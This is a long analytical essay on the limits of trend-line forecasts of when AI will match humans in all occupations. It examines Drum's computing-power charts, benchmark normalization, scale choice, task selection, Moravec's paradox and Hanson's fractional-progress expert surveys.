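# Can a straight trend line predict when computers will match humans in every occupation?

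## The argument and its five premises

Trend extrapolation is an old way of forecasting technology. Forecasters find a regular pattern in a quantity that has been measured for years and extend it into the future. Some apply the method to artificial intelligence (AI). They plot what machines have been able to do as well as humans over several decades, draw a straight line through the points, and read off the year in which the line reaches a level that stands for human ability in every occupation. This is the trend-line argument. Its conclusion covers all paid work, but its evidence is a fairly small set of measurements, and most of the dispute is about the steps that lead from the measurements to the conclusion.

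The American journalist Kevin Drum published a chart of this kind in Mother Jones (2017), with an article in which he told readers a robwould take their job within forty years. The chart tracks computing power in petaflops, or quadrillions of calculations per second. Drum wrote that this power had doubled every couple of years for seven decades, and he put the human brain at 10 to 50 petaflops. He predicted that visible progress toward AI would begin around 2025, that machines would have about a tenth of a brain's power around 2035, and that full human-level AI would follow in about 2045. He relied on a survey of machine-learning researchers for the dates when particular jobs would disappear.

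Drum also reported that the fastest computer of 2017 already had about the raw power of a brain but cost more than $100 million, and that the same power would probably cost less than $1 million within another ten years. The predicted date therefore depends heavily on which computers the trend line follows and at what price.

Drum also gave other dates. In *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?* (2013), also for Mother Jones, he introduced a graphic of Lake Michigan filling with water to show how steady growth can go unnoticed for a long time and then seem sudden. The lake filled up in 2025, as Kotak recalled in *Prashant Kotak's Shortform* after that year had passed. Drum later wrote in *Sam Altman says superintelligence is near*, a post on his blog Jabberwocking, that he would "stick with 2033" for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human level. That post has no chart or derivation,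 and one reader asked where the year had come from. Superintelligence in 2033 is hard to reconcile with human-level AI in 2045. Drum may have changed his mind as language models improved, which would be reasonable, but readers can't tell from a year alone what changed.

### How to make the chart

A forecaster makes five choices to get a crossing date. The first is the axis quantity, which is what the vertical axis measures, such as calculations per second, the length of a task, or a running count of milestones (dated events in which a machine first performs a named task as well as humans). The second is the start date, which largely fixes the window, the span of years whose data go into the fit. The third is the line, usually the one that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Its equation is *y* = *a* + *bt*, where *t* is the year and *b* is the yearly gain. The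 fourth choice is the threshold *y*\*, the value taken to mean that machines match humans across occupations. The fifth is to assume that *b* stays the same, which gives a crossing date of *t*\* = (*y*\* − *a*)/*b*.

The company Translated has published an unusually pure example of the argument. Its axis quantity is Time to Edit, the time per word that professional translators need to check and correct a machine's suggestion. The Next Web (2023) reported that this fell from around 3.5 seconds in 2015 to 2 seconds in January 2023. The threshold is one second, roughly what the same professionals need to check the work of a top human translator. A fall of 1.5 seconds over about eight years is 0.19 seconds a year, so the remaining second should take a little over five years, and the line crosses the threshold in 2028. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in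 AI* calls the trend since 2014 "surprisingly linear" and the crossing a "singularity". Futurism fairly objected that so bold a conclusion rested mainly on one number, and Translated, which sells translation services, has a commercial interest in it. The chart is still quite respectable as a forecast about editing machine translation. It becomes a full trend-line argument only if reaching one second per word is also evidence that computers can match humans in other occupations, such as nursing and electrical work.

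### The five premises

Written out, the argument needs all of the following:

1. Axis: some quantity measures how close machines are to humans across occupations.
2. Fit: the past values of that quantity lie near a straight line.
3. Continuation: the rate persists until the line reaches the threshold.
4. Threshold: a known value of the quantity means that machines match humans in all occupations.
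5. Error: the margin around the crossing date is narrow enough for confidence.

The first four premises produce a date, and the fifth, Error, justifies relying on it. Public debate tends to focus on Continuation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post of May 2026, places the burden of proof on whoever claims that the trend in AI capabilities will stop short of some alarming level. An objection in the forum discussion *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* holds that a past trend is poor evidence without a causal account of why it should continue, since the same method applied to a fast-growing company would eventually predict that it will become the entire world economy. Both sides can take the axis and the threshold for granted, though those two premises are at least as open to challenge as Continuation.

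In *Please God, no more about the Luddites*, on Jabberwocking, Drum reasoned that true AI can, by definition, do anything a human brain can do, and can therefore do any new job that AI creates. A reader complained that this assumes what it sets out to prove. It still has some force as an argument about unemployment, because it explains why new jobs would not help the workers who lost their old ones. But the definition doesn't specify how many petaflops true AI needs, and the Threshold premise requires that number.

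Doubts about separate premises also add up. If the five premises were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The premises are not really independent, and a predicted date can be right by luck even when a premise is false, so this figure only roughly indicates how much the argument requires.

### Tasks, occupations and "matching humans"

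A task is a piece of work whose result someone can judge, such as transcribing a recording or ringing up groceries. An occupation is the set of tasks one worker does, together with noticing which of them needs doing next. Drum wrote in Jabberwocking's *AI is going to replace low-wage workers* that AI would replace practically everyone, including cashiers. One reader replied that every cashier job she had held also involved cleaning the floor, stocking shelves and helping customers who could not follow instructions. A machine that beats her at the till has matched her in only one of those tasks. Other readers thought employers would reorganise the work, replacing the shop with a warehouse or hiring a cleaning firm for the floors. In that case the occupation would disappear even though no machine had learned all of it.

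AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes these ideas with two definitions in its surveys of machine-learning researchers. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The surveyed researchers have put FAOL decades later than HLMI, although the two might be expected to coincide because occupations consist of tasks. The trend-line argument as stated above concerns something close to FAOL, but its data are nearly always about tasks.

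Neither definition requires that anyone has lost a job. Computers can match humans in a laboratory or a demonstration long before they replace them at work. In October 2016 Otto, a trucking subsidiary of Uber, delivered 2,000 cases of beer over 120 miles of Colorado with no driver at the wheel. Drum wrote in 2017 that the technology would reach full production within a few years and put millions of truck drivers out of work. In his later post on low-wage workers, he still counted two million American truck drivers among those whom AI would replace, and wrote that large-scale replacement was "still a few years away". A chart of milestones would include the beer delivery but could not show the delay in replacing drivers.

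### Straight on which scale?

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances up the axis stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A straight line on this scale means that a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, and so has a constant doubling time, whereas on an ordinary scale it means that the quantity grows by the same amount every year. If the quantity is now *y*₀ and doubles every *d* years, it will reach the threshold *y*\* in *d* × log₂(*y*\*/*y*₀) years.

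The same data look very different on an ordinary scale and a logarithmic one. Drum used an ordinary scale for a quantity that keeps doubling, so seventy years of growth are invisible and the end looks like an explosion. On a logarithmic scale, the same history would be a straight line. Benjamin Todd, in a newsletter post, printed both versions of another trend, the length of computer tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, and the contrast is just as stark.

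The choice also affects the date. Translated's two reported figures, 3.5 seconds and 2 seconds, fit a constant yearly fall of 0.19 seconds and a constant yearly fall of about 7% equally well. The first pattern reaches one second in 2028, and the second around 2033. Translated has many more than two data points, and its remark about linearity favours the earlier date. But the fall cannot stay linear indefinitely, because editing would then take no time at all about five years after reaching one second.

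### What a confident projection would be

A crossing date is a single year, whereas a forecast that accounts for uncertainty is a probability distribution over years. Surveys can ask for several points on that distribution. The one revisited in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* asked experts for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone. A forecaster can also give just one point. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* puts the chance of artificial general intelligence (there, a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans) by 2035 at more than 50%. That claim is useful, and it is compatible with a large chance that the year is 2050 or later.

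Here a projection counts as confident if it places 90% probability within a ten-year span, which for a bell-shaped distribution means a standard deviation of about three years. This threshold is arbitrary, but it is close to what people assume when they plan a career or a pension system around a date.

It is also hard to meet. Drum puts the brain's computing power at 10 to 50 petaflops, a fivefold range, or 2.3 doublings. If computing power doubles every two years, that range alone moves the crossing date by almost five years. His own dates imply slower growth. They have computers going from a tenth of a brain to a whole one in ten years, which means doubling about every three years, and the range then moves the date by seven years. Errors in the slope matter more the further away the threshold is. If the true growth rate is 20% below the fitted one, a crossing predicted in twenty years would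 take twenty-five.

Even in chess, which has excellent records, people can disagree about when computers matched humans. Andy Jones writes in his essay *Horses* that computer chess improved by 50 Elo points a year for forty years (Elo is a rating system in which the gap between two players gives their expected results). He adds that a human grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later. By the usual formula, which counts a draw as half a win, that swing takes about 760 points, or fifteen years at the stated rate, so either computers improved faster than usual in that decade or Jones was rounding. Either way, the date when computers matched grandmasters shifts by ten years or more depending on whether matching means winning 10% of games or 90%.

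Statistical software can calculate a prediction interval for any extended line. This is the range in which a future value should fall with a stated probability if the fitted model is right. The interval reflects the scatter of the points and the uncertainty of the slope. The calculation takes the axis and the threshold as given and assumes the trend will continue, so a narrow interval does not by itself establish Error.

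### Why people use it anyway

Extending a trend line is appealing partly because reasoning from first principles about what machines can do has a poor record. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites an influential 2013 study by Frey and Osborne, who held that computers could perform only tasks whose rules a programmer could write out. Deep learning, in which a system learns from examples, overturned that view within a decade. Someone who simply extended a plot of past performance would not have needed a theory of what programmers can specify.

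Unlike a forecast that gives only a date, such as 2033, a trend line can also be tested long before its crossing date, because it implies a value for every year until then. For the start of 2026, Translated's straight line gives about 1.4 seconds per word and the constant-percentage curve gives about 1.6, so new measurements can begin to show which is more accurate.

The arithmetic is easy to follow. In the abstract in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), Aschenbrenner adds half an order of magnitude a year from computing power to another half from better algorithms. Together they make a factor of ten a year, or 10,000 in four years, before any gain from turning chatbots into agents. The language models GPT-2 and GPT-4 were four years apart, and he likened the progress between them to that from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler. He wrote that another such jump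 made human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Simplicity helps a chart spread, but Thompson, writing about the task-length trend, warns that a measure that becomes a meme gets less precise as it gets more popular.

The claim that the method does without intuition needs more qualification. The trend line runs through measured data, but no count of orders of magnitude shows that GPT-4 resembles a high-schooler. Aschenbrenner supplied that comparison himself. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, classed asking what percentage of the way to human-level AI the field has come among the most judgement-driven ways of forecasting it. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* keeps a running percentage of this kind, with a justification for each step. It stood at 92% in March 2025, after Google released a set of models for controlling robots. Anyone could fit a line through those percentages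 and extend it to 100, but the data would be one man's impressions.

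## What the vertical axis measures

Drum's petaflops are a poor fit for the Axis premise, which is about closeness to human ability. Petaflops are an excellent unit, but they measure what goes into a machine, not what it can do. Forecasters who try to plot ability itself have mostly used five kinds of quantity.

### One unit of each quantity

A running count of milestones rises by one for each entry on somebody's list, and an entry can be anything from winning at Scrabble to driving a truck across Colorado.

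The share of a fixed task list is the number of tasks computers can do divided by the length of the list. It is measured in percentage points, and its value depends on which tasks are on the list and how much weight each one gets. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, part of the 2026 AI Index, reports that the accuracy of AI agents on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, while robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks. An index that gives equal weight to the agents' latest result and the robots' result stands at about 39%. With the same two results, an index that gives computer tasks nine-tenths of the weight stands at about 61%.

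A benchmark is a standard test with a score. Forecasters often rescale the score so that some starting score is 0% and the human score is 100%. One percentage point is then a hundredth of the gap between those two scores, so its size depends on both.

A single scale of intelligence puts machines, and sometimes people and animals, on one line. The popular versions are sketches with no unit at all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a serious version from 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

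score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The data cannot fix the zero or the size of the unit, so the researchers gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On a benchmark with that slope, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which needs a measure of quality in order to track the price of AI services, constructs a similar scale with an equally arbitrary origin and unit.

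The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research organisation, publishes the best-known series. One unit is a minute or an hour of a skilled person's work, or one doubling if the axis is logarithmic. This is much easier to interpret than a capability of 2.65, but it is unclear whether going from one hour to two takes as much progress as going from one month to two.

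### Why straightness depends on the labels

Some scales rank systems without measuring how far apart they are. The OECD, for example, grades AI language ability in numbered levels described in words. At level 1 a system matches keywords, as a simple web search does, and at level 2 it writes grammatical sentences and solves basic problems. Level 2 is clearly more advanced, but nothing in the descriptions makes the step from level 1 to level 2 as large as the step from level 2 to level 3. Relabeling level 3 as level 10 would leave the ranking unchanged.

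Relabeling the vertical axis can make a series that rises every year follow any rising curve. For example, if each value is replaced by the number of years the series took to reach it, the label at time *t* is *t*, and the plot is a straight line. Squaring the new labels bends the line upward, and taking their square roots bends it downward. All of these charts rank the years in the same order.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, wants AI researchers to adopt the measurement theory used in other sciences, which classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without changing what they represent. An ordinal scale only ranks things, so its numbers can be replaced by any others that keep the same order. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences in the quantity measured, so only the zero and the size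 of the unit can change. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so only the unit can change. A straight line stays straight when the zero or the unit changes, so straightness on an interval or ratio scale can be evidence about the quantity measured. On an ordinal scale, it reflects only the choice of numbers.

In board games, for example, computers reached champion level at draughts in 1994, at Othello and chess in 1997, and at shogi and Go in 2017. The vertical axis could show the number of games mastered or the size of the largest game tree among them (roughly, the number of ways a game can unfold).

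| Year | Games so far | Largest game tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1 | 10³¹ |
| 1997 | 3 | 10¹²³ |
| 2017 | 5 | 10³⁶⁰ |

After 1997, progress slowed to less than a sixth of its earlier pace when measured by the count, and to about two-fifths when measured by the exponent of the game tree. It sped up enormously when measured by the size of the tree itself. The dates are the same for all three, and we can't determine from facts about board games which column measures progress in AI.

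Mark Xu gives an example in which the right scale is clear. Someone has one dollar that grows at 10% a year and wants to know when it will become $10 billion. If she measures progress by the logarithm of her wealth, she is ten percent of the way there when she has $10, after about 24 years, and multiplying by ten gives the correct answer of roughly 241 years. If she measures progress in dollars, she reaches ten percent only at $1 billion, after about 217 years. Multiplying by ten then gives a forecast of about 2,170 years, which is too long by a factor of nine, because growing from $1 billion to $10 billion takes only 24 more years.

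A logarithmic scale works for money that is known from the start to grow by a fixed percentage. Nobody has a comparable law for AI. The same difficulty affects estimates of fractional progress, such as those the economist Robin Hanson has relied on. An expert who says that a field has come ten percent of the way must be using some scale, but usually doesn't say which.

Relabelling an axis does not by itself move a crossing date, but drawing a new straight line on the relabelled axis does, as with Translated's editing times. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year. Their scale tracks the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, with an *R*² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), so the same steady rise multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 each year. Extending the capability line to October 2028 gave them a time horizon of 17 weeks.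 Their conversion formula gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, up from 24 minutes for a model one year behind it on the trend. A straight line through those two time horizons would reach only about 11 hours three years later. Past growth in time horizons has been much closer to a constant multiple than to a constant number of hours, which is a good reason to prefer the longer forecast. But evidence of this kind requires a scale on which the size of a change has meaning, and a scale that only gives a ranking can't provide it.

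### Which tasks get counted

Equal steps would not help much if the axis covered the wrong tasks. The share of human tasks that computers can do depends on which tasks are counted, and there is no agreed list of everything humans do. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, points out that endless tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and endless others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered ancient scripts. Whoever writes the list can therefore push the computers' share toward 100% by adding easy tasks or toward zero by adding hard ones.

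This problem is somewhat less serious for the trend-line argument, because its threshold concerns occupations. Building a Dyson sphere, one of Narayanan's examples of a task no one can do, can be left off the list because nobody is employed to do it. But people are employed to pick stocks, so that task stays on. Even a complete list of paid work would leave open how finely to divide it, since the job of the cashier who also cleaned floors and helped confused customers could be one entry or fifty.

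The choice of which tasks to list changes the predicted date. Suppose a list has 100 tasks, and machines match humans at 60 of them and at two more each year. The trend line reaches 100% in 20 years. If a more careful compiler then adds another 100 tasks that machines can't do, the line takes 70 years to reach 100% at the same pace.

The way tasks get onto the list is also a problem. Researchers tend to record a milestone when a machine reaches it, or to build a benchmark when they think machines will soon make progress on it. A chart made only of milestones already reached leaves out the tasks machines have failed at and those nobody thought worth attempting. And if twice as many laboratories look for tasks on which to beat humans, the count will probably rise faster, even if the underlying technology improves no faster than before.

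Tasks also drop off the list because people often stop calling a technique AI once it becomes common and useful, a habit called the "AI effect". A compiler who overlooks old successes for this reason will undercount the early milestones and draw too steep a line. The AI effect can also make progress look smaller than it is. If machines have matched humans at 60 out of 100 tasks and someone removes 50 of the solved ones as "just software", the share falls from 60% to 10 out of 50, or 20%. Compilers can avoid these distortions by fixing the list before they see the results and keeping every task on it, but few lists covering several decades were made that way.

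### Moravec's paradox

Even a complete list of tasks would not show which ones computers will master first. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or do intelligence tests like an adult, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Computers do not master tasks in the order in which humans find them hard, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that perception and movement feel effortless because natural selection has refined them for roughly a billion years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems difficult only because humans have not yet mastered it.

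The paradox creates a sampling problem for a trend line. If machines had mastered tasks in random order, the tasks they had done would resemble those that remained, and the past pace would be a fair guide. But if they started with the tasks that suit computers best, the remaining tasks will tend to suit them less well, so the past rate will be too fast and the predicted crossing date too early. The gap between computer tasks and household tasks in the 2026 AI Index is consistent with this order.

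Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox is a poor guide to anything. He argues that nobody has tested it on a proper sample of tasks, and that it looks true mainly because AI researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both humans and machines or hard for both. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they naturally appear to show an inverse relationship. His counterexample is computer vision, which was a standard illustration of the paradox until deep learning on graphics processors greatly improved object recognition around 2012 and 2013. The scientific ideas behind that breakthrough were largely in place before Moravec published his book. A trend line drawn through earlier successes would have put the breakthrough too late.

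Narayanan's criticism of the evolutionary story is persuasive, but it doesn't make the trend line reliable. On his account, the recorded tasks reflect what researchers found interesting, so they are still not a random sample of human work. Moravec's account gives a reason to expect the line to be too optimistic, whereas Narayanan's leaves the direction of the error unknown.

### The chart of benchmarks against human performance

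One popular chart tries to avoid lists by putting many benchmarks on a common scale. Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, published the original as part of a case for tests that change as models improve. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 update, gives the formula for a score *X*:

(*X* − Human) / |Start − Human|.

"Human" is the human score on the benchmark, and "Start" is the best baseline reported in the benchmark's own paper. The start is always at −1 and human performance at 0. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* multiplies the values by 100 and covers 1998 to 2023. Henshall's (2023) TIME article, *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, shows the chart with the start at 0% and human performance at 100%. This moves the zero but doesn't change the shape of the curves.

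So 0% means the ability of whatever system the benchmark's creators tried first, not a lack of any ability, and later scores depend heavily on that starting point. ImageNet is an image-recognition test with 1,000 categories. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives error rates of 28% for the winning program in 2010, 16.4% for the 2012 winner, AlexNet, and 5.1% for humans. Starting from the 2010 winner, AlexNet had covered 51% of the distance to human performance. If the first program had made errors on half the images, the same AlexNet would stand at 75%. If we start from the 2010 winner again but count every halving of the error rate as an equal step, AlexNet stands at only 31%.

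The human-level end of the scale is also imprecise. In February 2015, a program passed the 5.1% human error rate on ImageNet with 4.94%, a gap of 0.16 percentage points, but researchers have found that around 6% of the dataset's labels are wrong. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* puts the time from average human to superhuman performance at two years for ImageNet, and the time from above average to superhuman at 18 years for limit hold 'em, a form of poker. The poker dates are rough because developers tested their programs almost exclusively against professionals and other programs, but a single line at 100% still hides large differences in how long programs take to go from human level to superhuman.

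The chart's labels can also mislead. Our World in Data replaced the benchmarks' names with the abilities they were meant to test. MNIST, a set of single handwritten digits, became "Handwriting recognition", and HellaSwag, which asks for the likely continuation of a short scenario, became "Predictive reasoning". These labels help readers who don't know the benchmarks, but they also make it easy to mistake a high test score for mastery of a whole ability. Kiela and colleagues had warned that models with superhuman scores still failed on simple challenge examples and faltered in real-world settings.

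Newer curves on the chart are steeper. Kiela and colleagues wrote that models once took decades to pass estimates of human performance and now routinely did so within a few years. Models caught up with humans on GLUE, a set of language tests, within a year, and even faster on its intended replacement, SuperGLUE. Faster progress surely explains some of the steepening, but the scaling would produce some of it anyway. A recent benchmark starts from recent systems, which may already be close to the human score, and the formula stretches whatever gap remains to the full height of the chart. If a new benchmark's best baseline were one point short of the human score and a slightly better model closed the gap within a week, the curve would be nearly vertical. Choosing harder tests has the opposite effect. Contextual AI reports that the curves became slightly less steep after SuperGLUE, when researchers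 made much harder benchmarks and began testing models with few or no worked examples.

Percentage scores also have a ceiling. Near the top of a test, even large differences in ability can produce small differences in score, which is one reason curves flatten after a steep rise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) systematically studies this saturation, the stage at which a benchmark stops separating the best models. In some domains that Stanford HAI covers, the top 15 models are within as little as three percentage points of each other. Scores often rise unevenly on the way to the ceiling. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) describes continuous growth on some benchmarks, and stagnation and sudden bursts on others.

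Henshall argued that progress would continue mainly because of growth in computing power and data, and better algorithms. That argument can be right whether or not the chart is sound. But the chart's steep curves are weak evidence that machines are approaching human ability in general at an increasing rate.

### What a crude scale can still show

Some critics reject a common axis. Expertium (2025), in *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401. The same model could write Python code and speak dozens of languages. Expertium argued that no human has this mix of strengths and weaknesses, so humans and AI can't be coherently placed on one line.

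One reader objected that the test was unfair because language models produce word fragments called tokens, so counting words is about as natural for them as speaking until one has said 269 words beginning with T would be for a person. Another reported that a newer model got the word count right. This reader accepted that abilities were uneven but expected machines to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. If so, a single line would describe the transition reasonably well, because the unevenness would matter only briefly. Expertium still held that one dimension would be a poor way to describe it, even if machines did surpass humans broadly.

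Both sides have a point. How far an average misleads depends on how large the gaps between abilities are relative to the speed of overall progress. If different abilities reach human level within five years of each other, a crude average will be wrong by a few years at most. If robots reach it 30 years after programming assistants do, the average won't show how late the last abilities arrive, which someone asking about all occupations needs to know. The five-year figure was an expectation, so it can't settle the matter by itself.

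The trend line is easiest to defend as evidence of direction. When every component of an index rises, the index rises whatever positive weights it uses. *Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions* used questions rated for difficulty on several separate scales and found that language models improved consistently on every dimension it could observe. By 2023 or 2024, the models had overtaken good students aged 13 to 14 wherever the comparison was feasible. A scale also doesn't need equal units to show that one score is higher than another. If a machine has passed humans on some scale, it has still passed them after any relabelling that keeps the order. An ordinal axis can therefore record a crossing, but it can't show how many years away a future crossing is.

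Estimating the rough pace of progress is harder, but still possible. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot really capture a model's abilities. They defend their scale on the grounds that its rankings broadly match users' experience and that it predicts time horizons better than most individual benchmarks do. A forecaster can use such a scale to learn something about whether the next two years will bring a lot of progress or a little, but not to find the year in which machines will match electricians, because electricians have no score on it.

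A better axis would start from a sample of tasks drawn from actual occupations and fixed in advance, with weights that the compiler had to defend. It would use a unit that keeps its meaning over the whole range, as hours of work roughly do, and it would show several levels of human skill instead of a single human line. It would also need a reliable way to link older tests to newer ones. *The Price of Intelligence* makes this link explicit by first fitting ten anchor benchmarks, so that a few scores on recent tests cannot distort the scale that older and newer tests share.

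People are already trying to add human levels to the axis. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* extends Ho and colleagues' method to human test results to explain what a capability score of 2.54 means. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single score with four. But its table of test-takers and benchmarks is only 6% full, with about six scores for the average test-taker. Repeated runs of the model settled on different answers, so the analysts had to add an assumption about how different groups of humans rank to get a stable result. The order of the human levels on that axis is therefore partly assumed, and measuring it would require tests that give the same questions to novices, skilled workers and machines.

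## Robin Hanson's estimate from fractional progress

Researchers who have worked on one problem for decades may have a sense of how far it is from a solution, even if no benchmark measures it. Robin Hanson based a forecast on this idea. He had worked as an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he went to a conference on uncertainty in AI and compared the talks with what he remembered from two decades earlier. The demonstration of a program that wrote sentences about simple videos impressed him most. Human judges rated 26.7% of the sentences true.

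In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson (2012) guessed that AI had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, at least in the areas related to probability that he knew best. He had noticed no acceleration. A few other people at a conference who had also spent twenty years in the field roughly agreed.

If a field's pace stays constant, dividing the years elapsed by the fraction of progress made gives the total time it needs to reach human-level ability. A field that has covered 5% of the distance in 20 years would need 400 years in total, with 380 remaining. At 10%, it would need 200 years, with 180 remaining.

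Hanson at first concluded only that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries. In *The Age of Em*, a talk about his book of the same name, he put the figure at two to four centuries. The book describes an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of human brains, which he expected to arrive before the usual kind of human-level AI. In the book, he wrote that half of the subfields would reach human level in two to four centuries, and that a broadly capable AI would probably take even longer because it would need most of them.

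Each trend line in Hanson's estimate plots an expert's impression of the distance covered, with 100% as the threshold. The line has only two points, one at the start of the window and one at the end. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so there is no scatter from which to calculate a prediction interval.

The division also magnifies small errors. An expert's answer of 5% gives a total of 400 years, but the total would be 333 years if the right answer were 6% and 500 if it were 4%. Probably no one can judge the state of a research field to the nearest percentage point.

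### Whom Hanson asked

Over the next five years, Hanson put the same question to researchers he met at conferences, workshops and private events. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page the group kept updating, collects their answers. The last column of the table below extends each answer in a straight line.

| Researcher | Subfield | Asked | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Human level reached |
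|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | None | 2392 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | None | 2192 |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | 2013 | Under 1% | Not given | After 3990 |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | Not given | 2093 |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | 2013 | Over 100% | Not given | Before 1993 |
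| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Faster | After 3990 |
| Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 2014 | 5% | Slower | 2394 |
| Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 2015 | 10% | Slower | 2195 |
| Margaret Boden | None in particular | 2015 | 5% | Not given | 2395 |
| David Kelley | Big data analysis | 2015 | 5% | Faster recently | 2395 |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% | Faster recently | 2196 |
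| Jeff Legault | Robotics | 2016 | 5% | Faster recently | 2396 |
| Thore Husfeldt | Understandable explanation | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Not given | After 5990 |

Kautz also told Hanson that constraint satisfaction, the search for values that meet a set of conditions, had been at human level twenty years earlier. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave no percentage but said that speech recognition and machine translation had become usable in twenty years, while deeper question answering still had far to go.

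Hanson's sample is small and consists of people he happened to meet. Open Philanthropy used "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example of a group not selected by objective criteria. Hanson asked about each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, a precaution that makers of milestone charts often neglect. This reduces the bias from choosing tasks after the fact but doesn't make the respondents representative.

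Hanson's remark about steady progress describes the early answers better than the later ones. AI Impacts' summary mentions only one researcher who saw acceleration, but the list on the same page has four. Three of the four were added after the page was first published, and all three said progress had accelerated within the previous five years.

### From 372 years to 24

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied the method to the answers Hanson collected from about 15 experts and to a larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. The larger survey asked how much of the distance to human-level performance a subfield had covered since the respondent started working in it. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 responses, leaving out those that said the subfield had already reached human level. It assumed that progress would continue at a constant pace and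 that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield reached human level.

| Sample | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's respondents | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all | 36 | 2056 |
| At least 20 years in the subfield | 142 | 2162 |
| At least 10 years in the subfield | 86 | 2106 |
| Less than 10 years in the subfield | 24 | 2044 |
| Answers about machine learning as a whole | 32 | 2052 |
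| Answers about narrow subfields | 44 | 2064 |

The figure of 372 years looks more precise than it is, because it depends on a round number, 5%, that several people happened to choose in 2012. Progress of 5% in twenty years implies 400 years in total, and subtracting those twenty years and the eight from 2012 to 2020 leaves 372.

Most of the tenfold gap between 372 and 36 years seems to come from differences in the respondents' experience. Hanson questioned only people with at least twenty years in their field. The 2016 survey included only eight people with that much experience, and 69 with less than ten years.

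Two invented examples show how strongly experience can affect the forecast. Suppose a researcher with five years in a subfield thinks it has covered 15% of the distance in that time. The whole distance would take 33 years, which leaves 24 from 2020, the same as the median for people with less than ten years' experience. A researcher with twenty years in the subfield who thinks it has covered 12% gets 143 years from 2020, almost exactly the median for the eight veterans. The second forecast is six times as long as the first because it divides twenty years, rather than five, by a similar percentage. If people tend to name a modest percentage whatever period they have in mind, their forecasts depend largely on how long they have worked in the subfield.

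AI Impacts offers two explanations. Progress may have sped up, in which case veterans are averaging the recent gains with many slow years, or newer researchers may overestimate the progress they have seen. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their subfield was accelerating, as did four of the nine people (44%) who answered the question in Hanson's survey. If the acceleration is real and continues, even the shorter forecasts may be too long. If it was temporary, the veterans' estimates, which cover a longer period, are a better guide.

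Experience doesn't explain the whole difference, since the veterans in the 2016 survey still gave 142 years, compared with 372 from Hanson's respondents. Eight answers are too few to establish the reason, but the mix of fields probably contributed. The 2016 survey covered only machine-learning researchers, whereas Hanson's included people working on analogical reasoning and knowledge representation.

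Another result casts doubt on the answers themselves. The forecast for machine learning as a whole was 12 years earlier than the forecast for its narrow subfields. If human-level performance in the whole field requires it in every subfield, the whole field can't get there first. People may have been expressing optimism about their field more than estimating how far it was from human-level performance.

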